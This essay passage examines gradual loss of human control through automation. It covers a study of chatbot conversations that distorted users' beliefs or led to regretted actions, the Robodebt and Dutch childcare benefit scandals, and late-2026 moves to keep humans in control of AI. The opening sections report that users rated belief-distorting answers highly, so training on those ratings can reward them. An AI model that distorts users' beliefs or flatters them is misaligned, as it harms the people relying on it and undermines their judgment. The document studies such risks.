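| Moderate or severe potential of any type, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

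Some users immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Such cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

Rates this low are sensitive to classification errors. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test. On a four-level scale, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

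The researchers studied the trend in over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics cannot explain the whole increase. A change in who gives ratings might explain it. For instance, as models make fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

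Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also rated conversations highly when they had come to believe something false, but gave low ratings when they had acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. People may therefore fail to notice the distortions they most need to correct. Training a chatbot on these ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers tested one model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, and found that selecting answers by its scores did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

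The study did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so it cannot show whether the effects accumulate even in one person's life. It is even weaker evidence about institutions. In stage 4 of the benefits office example, the program closes 950 claims a day without a conversation with anyone, so every chat between an officer and a chatbot could score "none" even though the officers had lost control of nearly all the claims. And an officer who relies on a chatbot for advice about her marriage may still judge claims well.

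### Heavy use can mean more power or less

Measuring how much an organisation uses AI would not show how much control it has lost. Suppose two benefits offices both let a program close 95% of claims. In one, when the director changes the overtime rule on Monday, the program follows it by Wednesday, and officers regularly reopen claims and pay what the office owes. In the other, a rule change takes a year and nobody remembers how to reopen a claim. The first office may have more control over its results than when it had 20 officers, while the second has lost most of its control.

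Better indicators would measure what people can still do.

| Indicator | How the office could measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions a person could reverse | Count the closed claims that an officer can reopen without a programmer | Officers may have the authority but no time to use it |
| How often overrides succeed | Follow 100 overrides and count the claimants whose payments change and stay changed | Officers may attempt only the easy ones |
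| Time needed to change a rule | Count the days from the director's instruction to the first decisions that follow it | Small changes may be quick when large ones are not |
| Time needed to resume manual work | Switch off the program for some claims and see how many officers can decide | Staff may prepare for a planned exercise |

Whether overrides succeed is especially informative because a right of review does not always give the reviewer the power to decide. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), a department or tribunal reviewer of one automated assessment in Australia can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If neither the data nor the rules have changed, it may well reach the same result.

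The time needed to resume manual work matters because claims keep arriving in the meantime. Suppose the office has two officers left when it has to abandon its program, and can add three trained officers at the end of each month. It will have 20 again after six months. By then, assuming 20 working days a month, about 63,000 claims will be waiting, and the officers will have no spare time to clear them. These figures are invented, but they show how an office can be able to reverse a decision in principle and still find the resulting backlog unacceptable.

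### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers then reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details.

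*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the official inquiry's account of how the department removed these checks:

1. In pilots in 2015, staff still handled cases manually, but the department treated the employer's figure as sufficient to raise a debt if the recipient did not reply.
2. The department made recipients responsible for disproving the figure, sometimes for income from five years earlier. Its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.
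3. In 2016 it moved the process online. Where a recipient gave no acceptable explanation, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period and calculated a debt.
4. To keep people online, staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters, and the department told officers to send callers to the website.

After a trial with about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. Previously, officers had that many files to review in a year.

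Spreading income evenly across the year misstated the fortnightly earnings of anyone whose pay varied. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest. She correctly reported no income in those 13 fortnights. The system could divide $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights, assign $1,000 to each, and generate a demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to. The law required the department to use her actual earnings for each fortnight. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

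| Date | Warning or challenge | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may not comply with the law | The proposal to Cabinet does not mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The media report wrong debts and a young man's suicide | Ministers defend the scheme |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman criticises how the system works but accepts that its debts are accurate | Ministers cite his report as proof that the scheme is lawful |
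| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice rejects averaging | Nobody has the advice finalised or acts on it |
| September 2019 | With two court cases under way, the Solicitor-General advises that averages alone cannot prove a debt | The government prepares to settle the second case |
| November 2019 | The second case ends with a court declaration against averaging | The government stops raising debts from averages alone |

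The scheme therefore continued for almost three years after its errors became public knowledge. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017) found problems with its usability and transparency, but clearer letters would not have made the calculation lawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commissioner, who was dismayed that the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator, the administrative tribunal and a legal oversight office had all failed to hinder the scheme.

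Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department complied in those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish these rulings. In the first of the two court cases, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

Stopping the calculation was much easier than repairing the damage, and the suicides could not be reversed. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth $1.751 billion. In June 2026, a court approved another $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that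 in September the government was still preparing a law to exempt these payments from tax.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But the software only did simple arithmetic. Officials chose the method, concealed the legal problem from Cabinet and kept going, while ministers wanted the savings. Automation let them apply a bad rule to far more people than compliance officers could have handled. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. A government that had automated this work for decades might struggle to find people who could help.

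### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Software played a different part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where it took over much of the choice of whom to suspect. The tax authorities paid benefits in advance and checked many claims later. From 2013 they used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Officials still made the decisions, and the model did not issue the final demand for repayment. One of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found the use of this indicator discriminatory.

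Officials also chose cases in other ways. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used it, without first establishing what each family had done.

The outcome then depended mostly on how officials and judges read the law. If a parent could not show that she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs, the authorities reclaimed the whole benefit. In an invented example, a family that received €10,000 but could not prove a €300 payment would owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach for years, then ruled in October 2019 that the law did allow for proportionality.

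Even without the model, the anti-fraud team could have suspended whole groups of families, and the all-or-nothing repayment rule could have ruined them. If the rule had been proportionate, the model would still have subjected families to unequal suspicion, but a missing receipt would have cost them hundreds of euros instead of thousands. An audit of the software could have found the discrimination without revealing how harsh the rule was.

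Caseloads before and after are harder to compare in this affair than in Australia's, because the model selected files for officials instead of replacing a known number of reviews. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. By the end of 2020, officials estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. A lawyer for some of the families, journalists and two members of parliament had kept pressing for answers, and a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 described an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the next month, more than five years after the anti-fraud team stopped the payments. Compensation was still under way in 2025.

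Both scandals show that a democracy can reverse a harmful system while its courts, journalists and parliament remain independent of it. This counts against the idea that every loss is permanent. But both are well known partly because people eventually exposed and corrected them, so they cannot show how often correction fails. Nor do they show what would happen if the institutions that forced the correction depended on AI themselves, as the gradual-disempowerment argument predicts.

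Correcting one system may not prevent the next from causing similar problems. The Australian inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Services Australia reports that the government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. The New Daily argues that nothing had changed by April 2026. If its account of the newer assessment is right, people who review those assessments have less power than the tribunal members who cancelled Robodebt debts.

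### Resistance in late 2026

Resistance to losing control has recently become more visible, as Jedlička's account of social reactions would lead one to expect. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

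- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers inform governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to reach an international agreement on these guardrails. His main concern is AI that could improve itself without human direction. The guardrails would help a benefits claimant only if governments also applied them to their own software, and "step in" would need a much more exact definition.

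On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. The claimants whose litigation ended Robodebt could point to a law that specified how the department had to calculate income. The new case relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices, which give a judge a less direct basis for stopping a technology.

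Anthropic has voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that the company wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

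Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay. The forecasters expect a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. They estimate that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor predictor of how long it postpones these capabilities.

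Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, whereas Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. A pause would give institutions time to preserve their ability to take decisions back, if they chose to use the time that way, but even a long pause would not itself return any decisions to people.

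### Keeping a way back

A government could give delegation an expiry date. For example, the benefits office's permission to let its program close claims might lapse after two years unless parliament renewed it. The office would have to report how many wrong refusals it had found and corrected, and how long it would need to resume manual work. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But if only two officers remained, parliament could hardly refuse, because 900 claims a day would then go unpaid.

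Automatic expiry should not extend to protections. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended ending it for the flags that mark benefit recipients as vulnerable. If a protection expires without review, people can lose it as easily as they lost an officer's check.

An expiry date is therefore credible only if the office keeps enough trained staff. In the earlier example, keeping eight officers instead of two would shorten the return to manual work from six months to four and reduce the backlog from 63,000 claims to 30,000. While the system is running, the six extra officers could audit closed claims and decide others unaided, which should help them keep their skills. Their salaries would reduce the savings from automation, and managers would be tempted to cut the posts after a few years without a failure.

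Drills would show whether the reserve worked. For a week, the office could switch off the program for a random tenth of claims and ask the eight officers to decide those 100 claims a day from the original documents. They would have plenty of time, so the drill would test their access to files and knowledge of the rules rather than their speed. They might discover that they could no longer open a file without the program. According to Burnham's announcement, a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits, appears to have involved AI tools. An attack may therefore force an office to work without its software with no warning.

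None of this would show the combined effect of many delegations. A national audit body like the one the Australian inquiry proposed could keep a public total of delegations, compare it with a fixed starting year, and give more weight to decisions that can cost people their homes or liberty. It would need the power to inspect systems that agencies had failed to register. It could also record what agencies do after losing a case. If a tribunal finds a calculation unlawful, the agency should have to appeal or change the calculation for everyone within a set time. This rule might have ended Robodebt long before 2019.

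### Data that would decide the matter

To find out whether losses accumulate, researchers would need to follow the same kinds of decisions in several countries for at least ten years. They could choose the decisions at random from benefits, tax, policing, health and private services, and measure the four indicators every year. They would also record each attempt to return decisions to people, including failed attempts, and how long it took after the first public evidence of harm.

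If gradual disempowerment is under way, people's ability to reverse decisions should decline in several sectors at once, and a loss in one sector should make losses in others more likely. Attempts to restore human control should become rarer, slower or less successful. If delegation preserves control, AI use could rise steeply while overrides still worked and rules stayed easy to change. Control could also fall until a scandal provokes a reaction, and then recover. It would then be important to know whether it had returned to its earlier level.

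An ability that nobody tries to use can disappear unnoticed, so observation alone might miss a permanent loss. Governments could test for this by returning a random selection of delegated decisions to officials for a month each year. If offices that had delegated for ten years took much longer to recover than comparable offices that had delegated for two, the losses would be accumulating, even where the software had worked perfectly.
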